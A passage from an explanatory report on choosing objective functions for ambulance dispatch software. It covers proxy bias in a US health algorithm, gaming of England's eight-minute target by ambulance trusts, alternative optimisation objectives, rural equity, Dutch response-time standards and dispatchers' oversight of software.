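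Checking the software's accuracy against the same proxy would not have revealed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional validity tests as a reliable measure, and that the model would have passed too. To see how much the choice of measure mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different outcomes, then looked at the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

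| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but almost as good at finding those with avoidable costs. Its top group accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model. Because the programme saved money mainly by preventing emergencies, switching to the better measure of need gave up little of those savings.

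The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the software to predict an index that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The OECD cites this case as one in which developers and experts cut the bias by over 80%. That figure comes from a test on the manufacturer's data, and in 2019 the improved version was still only planned for a future round of development.

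Software that decides where to send police officers has a similar problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that such systems use past arrests as a proxy for future crime, which nobody can observe directly. A transport planner could make the same mistake by treating past bookings as a measure of need. Patients who cancelled appointments because they couldn't afford the ride would then appear to need no transport.

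### England's eight-minute ambulance target

England's ambulance services used a proxy much more closely related to patients' welfare than kilometres or spending. They had to reach 75% of category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The government hoped this could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 who had heart attacks. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, cite some evidence of a benefit. In Scottish research, 6% of cardiac arrest patients survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that reaching them within eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%.

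The services were supposed to meet the target by March 2001, but few did. From 2002 the government included the target in "star ratings", which gave each ambulance trust between zero and three stars. The government publicly named the trusts with no stars as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. The table shows how many of the trusts (32 in the first year and 31 after that) reached 75% of calls within eight minutes.

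| Year | Category A calls | Less urgent calls, with no eight-minute target |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 1 |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 1 |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 1 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 1 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 1 |

Trusts also had a longer limit for less urgent calls, 14 minutes in urban areas and 19 in rural ones, but it carried less weight in the ratings. The number of trusts that met this limit for 95% of such calls fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04.

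Some of the category A improvement existed only in the records. The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, found that one service had changed response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. It then examined the data from all English trusts. In accurate records, the number of responses should decline unevenly as the minutes pass, with no sudden change at eight. The inspectors predicted the number of calls in the minute after eight from the number recorded between 7 minutes 1 second and 8 minutes. In the suspicious trusts, the actual number was usually outside the predicted range. About a third of all trusts had "corrected" their times by hand. But odd patterns could also arise without cheating, as in one service that had spikes at every whole minute because its staff often rounded the times they entered.

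Trusts also defined emergencies differently. The share of calls placed in category A was five times as large at some trusts as at others. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms chose or changed a call's category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Other staff complained that some trusts moved ambulances to towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes, at the expense of rural patients. That would be a logical response to the target, and a program with the same objective might do it without anyone falsifying a record.

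The problems continued after the inspectors described them. A 2006 audit found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Some started the clock late, and some changed a call's urgency afterwards to match the response time. In Wiltshire, control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, although the inspectors had already named the service among the worst offenders.

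Later, services wasted ambulances to meet the target. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that they sent several vehicles to the same call to be sure that one would arrive within eight minutes, then recalled one in four before it got there. Patients with less urgent problems, for whom there was no target, sometimes waited several hours. A dispatcher who tried to limit the distance driven would have avoided many of these trips, so ignoring cost can harm patients too.

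Changing a recorded time is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, because it alters the measure without helping the patient. Sending several ambulances does get help to the patient, but it takes crews away from other patients, whom the target doesn't count. In Obermeyer and colleagues' case, the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, although the spending records were accurate and nothing like either practice occurred. Better auditing would have made no difference in that case, though it would have helped in England.

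Even with honest records, an eight-minute limit is a crude measure of survival. *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus* notes that the limit is based on cardiac arrests, which account for under 5% of ambulance work. The limit also works poorly for cardiac arrests. If a dispatcher could reach two cardiac arrest patients in 4 and 9 minutes, or both in 7.5 minutes, only the second plan would meet the limit for both. Under the Ontario survival formula, among 100 such pairs, about 20 patients would survive with the first plan and 13 with the second. A person might notice that the first plan was better, but a program that maximised the number of calls reached within eight minutes would always choose the second.

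According to Bevan and Hood's *What's measured is what matters* (2006), targets of this kind rest on the assumptions that a measured part can stand for the whole and that gaming does not matter. Neither assumption was safe in England. But the inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's results by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999, so most of the gain was probably real.

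### When saving money can help patients

A carrier could defend saving kilometres on the grounds that the money can pay for ambulances. Suppose a kilometre costs €2. In the straight-road example, the carrier saves €20 by making the patient wait 35 minutes longer, or about €34 per hour of extra waiting. Doing this 20 times a day would save €400 and add 700 minutes of waiting. If the carrier spent the €400 on extra crew hours that cut other patients' waits by more than 700 minutes, total waiting time would fall. For people going home after routine appointments, that could be a good trade-off.

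The savings help patients only if they are spent on patient care, and the carrier may keep them as profit. Some of the kilometres saved are also worth less than €2. If a crew is on duty all day, driving less saves fuel and wear but not wages, and such savings will seldom pay for another ambulance.

A better argument for the operator is that ambulances have to be rationed. No service has enough of them to reach every patient immediately, so any dispatch rule makes some patients wait so that others can be reached sooner. Optimisation can reduce the total wait even with a simple objective. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) presents a method for deciding which ambulance to send and where to station it afterwards, and reports reductions in mean response time of up to 30%. The mean doesn't show which patients wait, but a reduction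 that large could help many of them, including critical ones. This is a reason to optimise response time, but it doesn't directly support optimising kilometres.

Even a flawed proxy can do better than human judgement. In the American care programme, doctors considered patients above the 55th percentile of risk and helped to decide who enrolled. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the population. If the hospital had used the proxy alone, enrolling the same number of patients with the highest predicted costs, the figure would have been 4.7%. Choosing by predicted illness would have raised it to 7.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules and on factors missing from the data. But the doctors corrected only a small part of the racial bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, against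 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

England's target also supports the use of crude measures. Wales had the same target from 1999 but no star ratings, and when its ambulance service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%. The service missed those too, although it spent more per person than rural services in England. Scotland also reached fewer than 60% of category A calls within eight minutes. Despite the gaming, the star ratings probably got ambulances to English patients sooner. Bevan and Hamblin could not show how many lives this saved, because the ratings measured response times, not survival.

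A proxy is sometimes a better objective than the goal. *medR* (2026) trained software to recommend treatment in intensive care. Rewarding the program for patients' survival produced the worst results in tests on sepsis and mechanical ventilation, because a strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite good care. Rewarding it for stabilising the patient's body worked better. The researchers left mortality out of the reward and used it to check whether the proxy led to good treatment. A carrier that minimises kilometres without monitoring waiting times has no similar check on whether its proxy serves patients.

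The defence of cost saving is therefore strongest for a wasteful fleet of ambulances making planned trips. If its crews drive a hundred pointless kilometres a day, a program can cut many of them without making any patient wait noticeably longer. This roughly matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's third theorem, where small improvements in an incomplete objective also improve welfare. As the waste disappears, each further kilometre cut adds more to patients' waiting time, and an objective that helped them at first can start to harm them. The defence is weakest for urgent calls, because money saved on a patient's ambulance cannot compensate that patient for a lost chance of survival.

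## Putting patient outcomes into the objective

Designers who want planning software to protect patients have four main options. They can add a penalty for each minute a patient waits, cap each patient's wait, rank plans by patient safety and use kilometres only to break ties, or maximise the expected number of survivors. In the formulas, K is the fleet's total kilometres, Wⱼ is the wait of patient *j* in minutes, and tⱼ is that patient's response time, from the emergency call to the crew's arrival.

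| Design | Formula | Data and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per minute | minimise K + λ Σⱼ Wⱼ | When each patient is ready, driving times, and λ, the kilometres that one minute of waiting is worth |
| Hard limit | minimise K, subject to Wⱼ ≤ L for every patient | The same times, and L, the longest acceptable wait |
| Strict order | minimise H = Σⱼ wⱼWⱼ, then minimise K among the plans that tie | The same times, and a severity weight wⱼ for each patient |
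| Expected survival | maximise Σⱼ sⱼ(tⱼ) | Response times, each patient's condition, and a survival function s for each condition |

### A penalty per minute

In the straight-road example, the near ambulance adds 30 km and the patient waits 5 minutes, while the far one adds 20 km and the patient waits 40. With a penalty of λ km per minute, their scores are 30 + 5λ and 20 + 40λ. The near ambulance has the lower score and is chosen when λ exceeds 10/35, the earlier threshold of about 0.29 km per minute. At 0.5 km per minute, the near ambulance scores 32.5 and the far one 40.

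Every value of λ puts a price on patients' waiting time, and leaving the penalty out sets that price at zero. If a kilometre costs the carrier €2, then 0.29 km is worth about 57 cents, and a carrier that sets λ at 0.1 values a minute of a patient's time at 20 cents. No dataset contains the correct value, because choosing λ means judging how much to spend to spare a patient a minute's wait. A programmer who picks a round number because the test run looks sensible is making that judgement for thousands of patients, probably without realising it.

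Someone accountable should therefore choose the value of λ and publish it. For planned rides in Belgium, the insurance fund is a better candidate than the carrier, because it answers to the members who wait for the rides. For 112 calls, the federal health ministry would be the obvious choice. To decide, either could rerun a month of past rides at several values of λ and compare the resulting waits and kilometres.

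A single price is too crude when patients differ in how ill they are. In the earlier example with two patients and two ambulances, the first plan makes the critical patient wait 4 minutes and the stable patient 13, while the second makes them wait 12 and 3. If each minute of the critical patient's wait counts *w* times as much as a minute of the stable patient's, the plans' weighted waits are 4w + 13 and 12w + 3, so the first plan's is lower when *w* is above 1.25. A program that minimised the weighted wait would therefore need only a small difference in weight to send the near ambulance to the critical patient.

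The main weakness of a penalty per minute is that it adds waits together, so saving twelve patients 5 minutes each outweighs making one patient wait an extra 55. Squaring each wait before adding it makes long waits count for more. The near ambulance on the straight road then has the lower total if the penalty exceeds about 0.0063 km per squared minute. At that rate, extending a wait from 5 to 10 minutes adds about half a kilometre to the objective, while extending one from 40 to 45 adds 2.7 km. But the squared penalty is harder to explain to the person who has to approve it, because the penalty for an extra minute depends on how long the patient has already waited.

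### A hard limit

A limit is easier to understand and to write into a contract. With a limit of 30 minutes, the program can't send the far ambulance on the straight road, so it has to send the near one. With a limit of 45 minutes, it can send either, and it chooses the far one because that means fewer kilometres, just as it would with no limit.

Hard limits can leave the program without a solution on busy days. If every free ambulance is more than 30 minutes away, no plan meets the constraint, so the software needs a fallback. The bachelor's thesis *Dynamic Ambulance Redeployment and Ambulance Dispatching* (van der Zee, 2016) gives a simple one for emergencies. The program chooses among the ambulances that can arrive within the limit, and if there are none, it sends the closest.

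Designers can instead allow late arrivals and minimise their number, but this has a worse flaw. As van der Zee notes, an ambulance that arrives half an hour late then counts the same as one that arrives a second late. Suppose the limit is 15 minutes and two patients have been waiting, one for 16 minutes and the other for 10. Only one ambulance is free, and it is 4 minutes from each of them. It will be late for the first patient whatever happens, so the program sends it to the second. If another call comes in before the next ambulance is free, the program can pass over the first patient again, and this could go on for hours.

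A combination of penalty and limit avoids the problem:

minimise K + λ Σⱼ Wⱼ + M Σⱼ max(0, Wⱼ − L)

The last term adds a much larger penalty, M, for each minute beyond the limit. A plan always exists, waits below the limit still add to the objective, and a patient who is already late becomes more urgent with every minute. This is probably the best of the simple designs for planned transport, although someone has to choose three numbers instead of one.

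### Patient safety first, kilometres second

With a strict order, the program first finds the lowest possible weighted wait, H*, and then chooses the plan with the fewest kilometres among those that achieve it. It therefore never lengthens the weighted wait to save kilometres, however large the saving. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic objective because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

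Exact ties almost never happen, so a program that calculates times to the second will add 25 km of driving to bring an ambulance 5 seconds sooner. Traffic makes driving times uncertain by far more than 5 seconds, so the patient may gain nothing. Designers can allow a tolerance, ε, and let the program minimise kilometres among all plans with H ≤ H* + ε. For a single urgent patient with a weight of one, a one-minute tolerance means that saving kilometres can delay the ambulance by at most a minute.

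A dispatch program that accepts a limited delay to save money has to measure that delay from the fastest plan. If it only compares ambulances in pairs, with a limit of one minute per switch, it might replace an ambulance that is 5 minutes away with a cheaper one at 5.9 minutes, then replace that with one at 6.8, and continue adding delay.

Strict ordering suits emergency calls, because the people paying for the service would seldom want to delay a crew to save fuel. It is less suitable for routine journeys home. A carrier that drove an extra 40 km whenever this saved a passenger two minutes would soon have less money for crews, so its passengers might wait longer.

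### Maximum expected survival

Penalties and limits both use waiting time as a stand-in for harm. Erkut and colleagues wanted to count survivors directly when choosing where to put ambulance bases. Planners usually make this choice with a coverage model, which in its simplest form maximises Σᵢ dᵢyᵢ, where dᵢ is the number of calls from area *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if an ambulance can reach the area within the time limit and 0 if it can't. Erkut and colleagues replaced yᵢ with s(tᵢ), the chance of survival given the response time tᵢ to that area. They tested the approach on data from Edmonton, Canada, and concluded that survival models were better suited to placing ambulances than coverage models, which treat all response times within the limit as equal.

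Maximising coverage can put an ambulance in a different place from maximising survival. Suppose a service has one ambulance and expects 95 cardiac arrests in a town and five in a hamlet. From a base in the town centre, the ambulance reaches the town's patients in 3 minutes and the hamlet's in 20. From a base on the ring road, it takes 12 and 14 minutes respectively. With a 15-minute limit, the ring road base covers all 100 patients and the central base only 95, so maximising coverage puts the ambulance on the ring road. Under the Ontario survival formula, about 18 patients would survive with the base in the centre, compared with about two on the ring road.

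For dispatch, the same objective means choosing the assignments that give the most expected survivors. The main problem is a lack of data, since nearly all the survival functions are for cardiac arrest. If the designers leave strokes out because they have no survival function for them, the program will give no value to reaching a stroke patient faster. They could make up a function, but they would then be choosing a weight again, and it would look like a medical finding.

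An objective that measures only survival also leaves out pain, disability and fear. A person with a broken hip will almost certainly survive another hour on the floor, so every patient with even a slightly higher risk of dying would go first. In planned transport, where hardly anyone's life depends on the ambulance, all plans would score about the same.

### When a farther ambulance is the better choice

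None of these objectives always favours the ambulance with the shortest drive, and none should, because sometimes the nearest crew can't give the treatment the patient needs. Jagtenberg mentions patients who require an incubator or a psychiatric nurse. In other cases the nearest crew can help, but a farther one can help much more.

The King County formula for ventricular fibrillation can quantify this. If a basic crew reaches the patient 6 minutes after collapse and immediately starts CPR and gives a shock, but advanced life support begins only in hospital, at minute 16, the formula predicts a 13% chance of survival. Sending an advanced crew instead, which arrives at minute 8 and starts all three treatments immediately, would raise the chance to 23%. A program that compared only distances would still choose the basic crew. Sending both crews would give a 30% chance, which supports the Belgian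 practice of sending an ordinary ambulance along with the emergency doctor.

A dispatcher may also keep the nearest ambulance back to preserve coverage. In a widely used model that Jagtenberg describes, each ambulance is busy for a fraction *q* of the time. If an area with a share *d* of all calls is within reach of *k* ambulances, its expected coverage is

d(1 − qᵏ)

and losing one of the *k* reduces this by d(1 − q)qᵏ⁻¹. The first ambulance in an area is therefore worth much more than the third.

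Suppose *q*, the probability that an ambulance is busy, is 30%. A village with 20% of the calls has one free ambulance, and a town with the other 80% has three. Sending the village's ambulance reduces expected coverage by 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. Sending one from the town reduces it by 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3², or about 5 points. If a patient is 6 minutes from the village's ambulance and 8 minutes from the town's, sending the town's may be better. In the model, ambulances are busy independently of each other, which is doubtful on an icy morning, when many people fall within a short time.

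Whether the 2-minute delay is justified depends on the patient. It would do little harm to someone with a broken leg, but under the Ontario formula it would cut a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival from 9.5% to 5.9%. Suppose the village has a cardiac arrest once every 100 days and its ambulance would be away for an hour. The chance of an arrest in that hour is 1 in 2,400. Even if the ambulance's absence reduced that second patient's chance of survival by 15 percentage points, the expected loss would be about 0.006 points, against 3.6 points for the patient who has already called. Other life-threatening emergencies in the village would add to the 0.006 but could hardly make up the difference. Coverage can therefore be a good reason to delay help for a minor injury, but almost never for a cardiac arrest.

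### Testing the closest-idle rule

Researchers have known since 1972 that always sending the closest idle ambulance does not minimise late arrivals, but most studies still assume this rule, often without discussion. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei tested how much a service could gain by abandoning it. They simulated the Utrecht region in the Netherlands, with one type of ambulance and equally urgent patients. Each ambulance had a fixed base, and dispatchers had to send an ambulance immediately if one was free.

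They developed two alternatives. The first is a Markov decision process, which models the system minute by minute and calculates which choice in each situation gives the best long-run result. The number of possible situations grows quickly with fleet size, so the second is a faster heuristic for larger regions. Both methods are designed to leave the remaining ambulances well placed for the next calls.

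The heuristic is the rule mentioned earlier that cut late arrivals by 18% but raised the mean response time by 37%. Both can happen because, under a 15-minute limit, an arrival after 14 minutes counts as on time, just like an arrival after 5. The heuristic can therefore make one patient wait almost 15 minutes to improve the next patient's chance of getting an ambulance within the limit.

In 2014, Dutch ambulances reached 93.4% of the most urgent patients within 15 minutes, with an average response time of 6 minutes 41 seconds. If the simulated percentage changes applied to these national figures, late arrivals would fall from 66 to 54 per 1,000 calls, but the average response would take 2 minutes 28 seconds longer. Under the Ontario formula, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest at the average response time would fall from about 8% to 4%. The 12 patients per 1,000 who would now be reached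 in time would gain much less than that, because a patient who waits close to 15 minutes has only about a 1% chance of survival.

Jagtenberg and colleagues challenged the common belief that the closest-idle rule is close to optimal for minimising late arrivals, and their 18% improvement is strong evidence against it in the region they simulated. But the same result is a good argument against using late arrivals as the only objective. They note that a small change makes their Markov model minimise the average response time instead.

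A service can also improve coverage without making the current patient wait. Van der Zee simulated the same region and changed two decisions separately. The dispatch rule gave each ambulance that could arrive in time a score

η × (scaled travel time) + (1 − η) × (scaled loss of coverage)

and sent the one with the lowest score. Here η is a weight between 0 and 1, and at 1 the rule is the same as sending the closest. This cut late arrivals by 9.4%. The other change, an existing method by Jagtenberg and colleagues, left dispatch alone but sent each ambulance that finished a job to the base where it would add the most coverage, instead of to its home base. This cut late arrivals by 12.3%, and the best combination of the two kinds of rule cut them by 17.8%. An ambulance moves only when it has just become free and has to drive to some base anyway, so the method adds no extra trips. These results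 come from one simulated region, but they suggest that a service should improve where its free ambulances wait before it starts sending farther ones to patients.

### Patients outside the cities

A region's average can hide very poor service in its villages. If 5% of a region's urgent calls come from villages, ambulances can reach 95% of patients in time and still be late for every villager. Jagtenberg points out that most planning models maximise the number of people served, wherever they live, which benefits cities and disadvantages remote areas. An ambulance in a city has more patients within reach, so placing it there increases the total more.

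Aiming for equal service everywhere has the opposite problem, since it can make service much worse for most people to improve it a little for a few. Jagtenberg looked for a compromise in Bernoulli–Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Very low values count heavily because one factor close to zero pulls the whole product down.

Suppose 90% of people live in a town and 10% in a village, and a planner has three plans for placing the ambulances. The table gives the chance that a caller gets an ambulance in time. The last column gives the geometric mean of this chance over all residents, which ranks the plans in the same order as the product.

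| Plan | Town | Village | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ambulances in the town | 95% | 5% | 86% | 71% |
| One ambulance in the village | 90% | 45% | 85.5% | 84% |
| Equal service | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Maximising the average chance of a timely ambulance puts every ambulance in the town, for a gain of half a percentage point. Raising the lowest chance as far as possible leads to equal service, and a third of the town's callers lose the timely ambulance they would have had. The middle plan scores highest on the Bernoulli–Nash measure. Choosing that measure is still a value judgement, like setting the price of a minute, and a town resident could object that the middle plan helps fewer people overall.

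Jagtenberg also proposes that the service switch between several arrangements of its ambulances, so that the same places are not always badly covered. This makes people's chances more equal over a year, but it does not help a villager who falls ill on a day when the village is badly covered.

Residents can't challenge unequal service if they never see the figures. In 2025 the Dutch health minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the national response-time target applied to each region as a whole, and that regions received ambulance capacity on the same basis. But the minister had asked the ambulance services to publish response times for every municipality from 2026.

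Sometimes the problem is a shortage of crews, which changing the objective function can't fix. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a collection of written questions from MPs, members of the BBB party say that so many tourists visit the coastal province of Zeeland in summer that the ambulance service can't meet demand with its own staff. They say the service offers holiday cottages to paramedics from other regions, who bring their families and work shifts during their stay.

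### When the severity label is wrong

Severity weights and survival functions help only if the dispatcher knows what is wrong with the patient. Hoikka, Länkimäki and colleagues (2016) explain in *Medical priority dispatch codes* that overestimating a patient's risk ties up an ambulance that someone else may need, while underestimating it can harm the patient.

A program can allow for these errors by using probabilities instead of treating each label as certain. Suppose 60% of patients labelled critical and 10% of those labelled stable are in fact critical, and that a minute counts ten times as much for a critical patient as for a stable one. The expected weight is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 for a patient labelled critical and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for one labelled stable, a ratio of about 3.4. In the example with two patients and two ambulances, the near ambulance should go to the patient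 labelled critical if the ratio is above 1.25, so the program still assigns it correctly despite many wrong labels. If the labels were little better than guesses, the ratio would be close to 1 and the near ambulance would go to the other patient.

Better predictions could therefore improve dispatch even if nobody changed the weights, but only if they changed which patient gets the ambulance. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) found that, in Sweden, scores from a machine-learning model predicted hospital outcomes better than a standard set of triage rules or the priorities people had assigned.

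Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested this in a randomised trial, registered as NCT04757194. It ran from 2021 to 2024 in Uppsala and Västmanland, two Swedish regions with a combined population of 499,000 and 32 ambulances at peak hours. When an ambulance became free while at least two patients with low-priority calls were waiting, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see which patient had the highest risk score. In both groups, the dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls.

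The score combined the predicted chances of four outcomes. The researchers chose how much weight to give each one, so this kind of software also depends on human judgement. An abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew had a weight of 4, a drive to hospital with lights and sirens had a weight of 2, and treatment by the crew had a weight of 1. Hospital admission within 72 hours and death within 30 days counted together as one outcome, also with a weight of 1. These weights were intended to make the score behave like NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals calculate from vital signs such as pulse and temperature.

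The researchers judged each choice by the patients' NEWS when a crew arrived. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or if the patients tied.

| How the first patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the score | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with the score | 68.3% |
| By the score alone (estimated) | 72.2% |

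The trial included 1,245 such moments. The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the score (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). The result is promising but fragile. The researchers filled in missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they report that a different starting number could make the result lose its statistical significance. They had also planned for about 1,500 cases but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis.

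The groups were also uneven, with the score shown in 660 cases and hidden in 585. Some dispatchers may have repeated the draw when the computer hid the score. Patients' age and sex were similar in both groups, so this probably did not cause the effect. The patients dispatchers sent an ambulance to first had a median wait of 29 minutes with the score and 32 without it, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

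The trial has important limits as a guide to choosing an objective. It measured whether the sicker patient got an ambulance first, not whether patients lived longer or recovered better. Dispatchers left out cases where the patients' locations affected the decision, so a designer can't use the trial to decide how many extra kilometres or minutes a higher risk score should justify. The researchers included only low-priority patients to limit the harm from a wrong prediction.

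The results may also differ under other dispatch systems. Nurses answered the calls at both centres, which is fairly rare, and Spangler and colleagues suggest that the score could help more where call-takers have less medical training. *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, a 2026 study based on interviews with Swedish dispatchers about ambulance shortages, describes another arrangement at SOS Alarm, which ran 15 centres in 2025. Its staff answer 112 calls from the whole country but dispatch ambulances locally.

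### The Dutch response-time standard

The Netherlands is changing how it defines a timely ambulance, and the proposal involves several of the same choices. Each region currently aims to reach 95% of patients in category A1, the standard category for urgent calls, within 15 minutes. That time includes triage, when the control room questions the caller and decides how urgent the call is. The health minister announced a new standard in June 2026 in Ministerie van VWS's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026).

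| | Current standard | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Before triage | When the control room passes the call to the crew |
| A0 (vital functions failing) | No separate target | 97% within 15 minutes |
| A1 (other urgent calls) | 95% within 15 minutes | 95% within 15 minutes |

The Ministerie van VWS's draft *Regeling van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026) would take effect on 1 January 2027. A public consultation followed in August, according to *Wijziging streefnorm ambulancezorg* (2026), a notice on the news site Drimble.

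The minister's main argument is that the current way of timing responses encourages bad triage. Control room staff feel pressure to finish quickly, and in some regions ambulances leave before anyone knows what is wrong, then often have to turn back. *Beleidsreactie op de evaluatie Wet ambulancezorgvoorzieningen* (2026), an internal memo from the Ministerie van VWS, acknowledges that most regions miss the target anyway. In 2024, ambulances reached 95% of A1 patients nationally within 16 minutes 51 seconds. According to the memo, the A0 target is 97% rather than 100% because ice, fog or a blocked road can delay any ambulance, and crews should not have to endanger themselves or other drivers.

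Separating A0 from A1 seems to have helped. The ambulance services introduced A0 in 2024, and it made up 3% of urgent runs that year. Ambulances reached A0 patients 1 minute 39 seconds sooner than A1 patients, and the ministry found no increase in response times for the less urgent categories. The separation is a simple form of severity weighting and requires no change to the number of vehicles.

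The new measure, which starts the clock after triage, is harder to defend. Members of the Socialist Party told the minister that it would in practice lengthen the 15 minutes, and members of the PVV warned that the figures could improve without patients getting help any sooner. For example, if triage took 2 minutes on every call, the 2024 figure of 16:51 would become 14:51, and the country as a whole would meet the A1 target without any ambulance arriving earlier. The minister had already argued that triage can be very short when a life is in danger, and that for many A1 patients an extra minute makes no difference to the outcome. Both points are reasonable, but the patient's wait still includes the time spent on triage.

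The PVV members asked the minister to keep publishing the full time from the call to the ambulance's arrival, with the control room's part shown separately. This should be easy because, according to the memo, the services already record each phase. It would also give control rooms time to ask questions without hiding the delay. Control rooms currently have no target for how quickly they must answer the telephone, though the minister expects the services to introduce one.

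For A0 patients, the 15-minute target is a bigger problem than when the clock starts, because few patients in cardiac arrest survive a wait that long. The ministry relies partly on police officers, firefighters and trained volunteers. The control room also alerts them to every resuscitation, and they often arrive before the ambulance. That is a good reason to fund the volunteers, but it doesn't make 15 minutes a sensible target for the ambulance.

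The ambulance services' association wants to remove the A1 target from the regulation. The minister is keeping it so that insurers can still check whether ambulances arrive on time, and will review its effects after three years. The ministry defends using a percentage instead of an average, arguing that a timely arrival matters equally to everyone with the same medical need.

Changing when the clock starts can also change which ambulance a program selects. If triage takes 2 minutes, an ambulance with a 14-minute drive is late under the current standard and on time under the proposed one. A program that minimises late arrivals could then send that ambulance to an A1 patient even when a nearer one is available.

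## Human dispatchers and monitoring in use

Even a program with a well-chosen objective will make some bad assignments, because it relies only on its data. The data may not show that a crew is stuck at a level crossing, or that a patient has got worse since the call. A human dispatcher can correct some of these mistakes by overriding the software and choosing another ambulance, but only if they notice the mistake and have the time and freedom to act.

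### What the dispatcher needs to see

In the straight-road example, a dispatcher whose screen showed only "ambulance arriving in 40 minutes" would have no reason to object, since 40 minutes might be the fastest possible response. Four more pieces of information would give the dispatcher a reason.

| On the screen | In the example |
|---|---|
| Arrival time of the proposed ambulance | 40 minutes |
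| Nearest suitable free ambulance and its arrival time | The one at −5 km, 5 minutes |
| The patient's severity | Stable, planned ride |
| Reason for the software's choice | Saves 10 km |

The reason for passing over the nearer ambulance matters as much as the times. If that ambulance had no stretcher, or was the last one covering a town, the extra 35 minutes might be justified. An optimisation program can usually show the reason, because it has a score for each ambulance and a list of the constraints that ruled others out.

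This is harder with other kinds of software. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a program in Copenhagen that alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests without explaining its predictions. In the Swedish trial of risk scores, Spangler and colleagues gave dispatchers a little more information. The screen marked the patient with the higher score in red or orange, depending on the model's confidence, and dispatchers could click to see further details.

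Dispatchers cannot study every ride in detail. At 40 assignments an hour, spending 30 seconds checking each one takes 20 minutes of that hour. It would be better for the software to flag only the cases where a suitable ambulance could arrive much sooner than the proposed one, say by 10 minutes for a planned ride or one minute for an emergency.

### When dispatchers follow the software

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial of the cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). When the software flagged a possible arrest, a computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or only recorded the case. Dispatchers could ignore an alert or respond by immediately sending an ambulance and a doctor.

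The alerts did not significantly change how often or how quickly dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with an alert and 90.5% without one, and took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. They missed 22 of the 318 arrests for which they received a correct alert.

The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, because 82% of the alerts were false. Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%, but the dispatchers raised far fewer false alarms. Acting on every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, and dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests. But a dispatcher who sees more than four false alarms for every real one is unlikely to think that acting on every alert is worthwhile. Dispatchers could become similarly sceptical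 of flags about nearer ambulances if most of those ambulances turned out to be unavailable.

In the Swedish trial, too, dispatchers with the risk score chose the sicker patient slightly less often than the score alone would have. Both programs looked for sick patients, so the main danger was that people would reject good advice. Neither trial measured how often people accept bad advice, which is the danger with a program that minimises kilometres. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review, found only five studies of software that supports dispatch decisions. One was a randomised trial, and none tested a program that assigns ambulances to save money.

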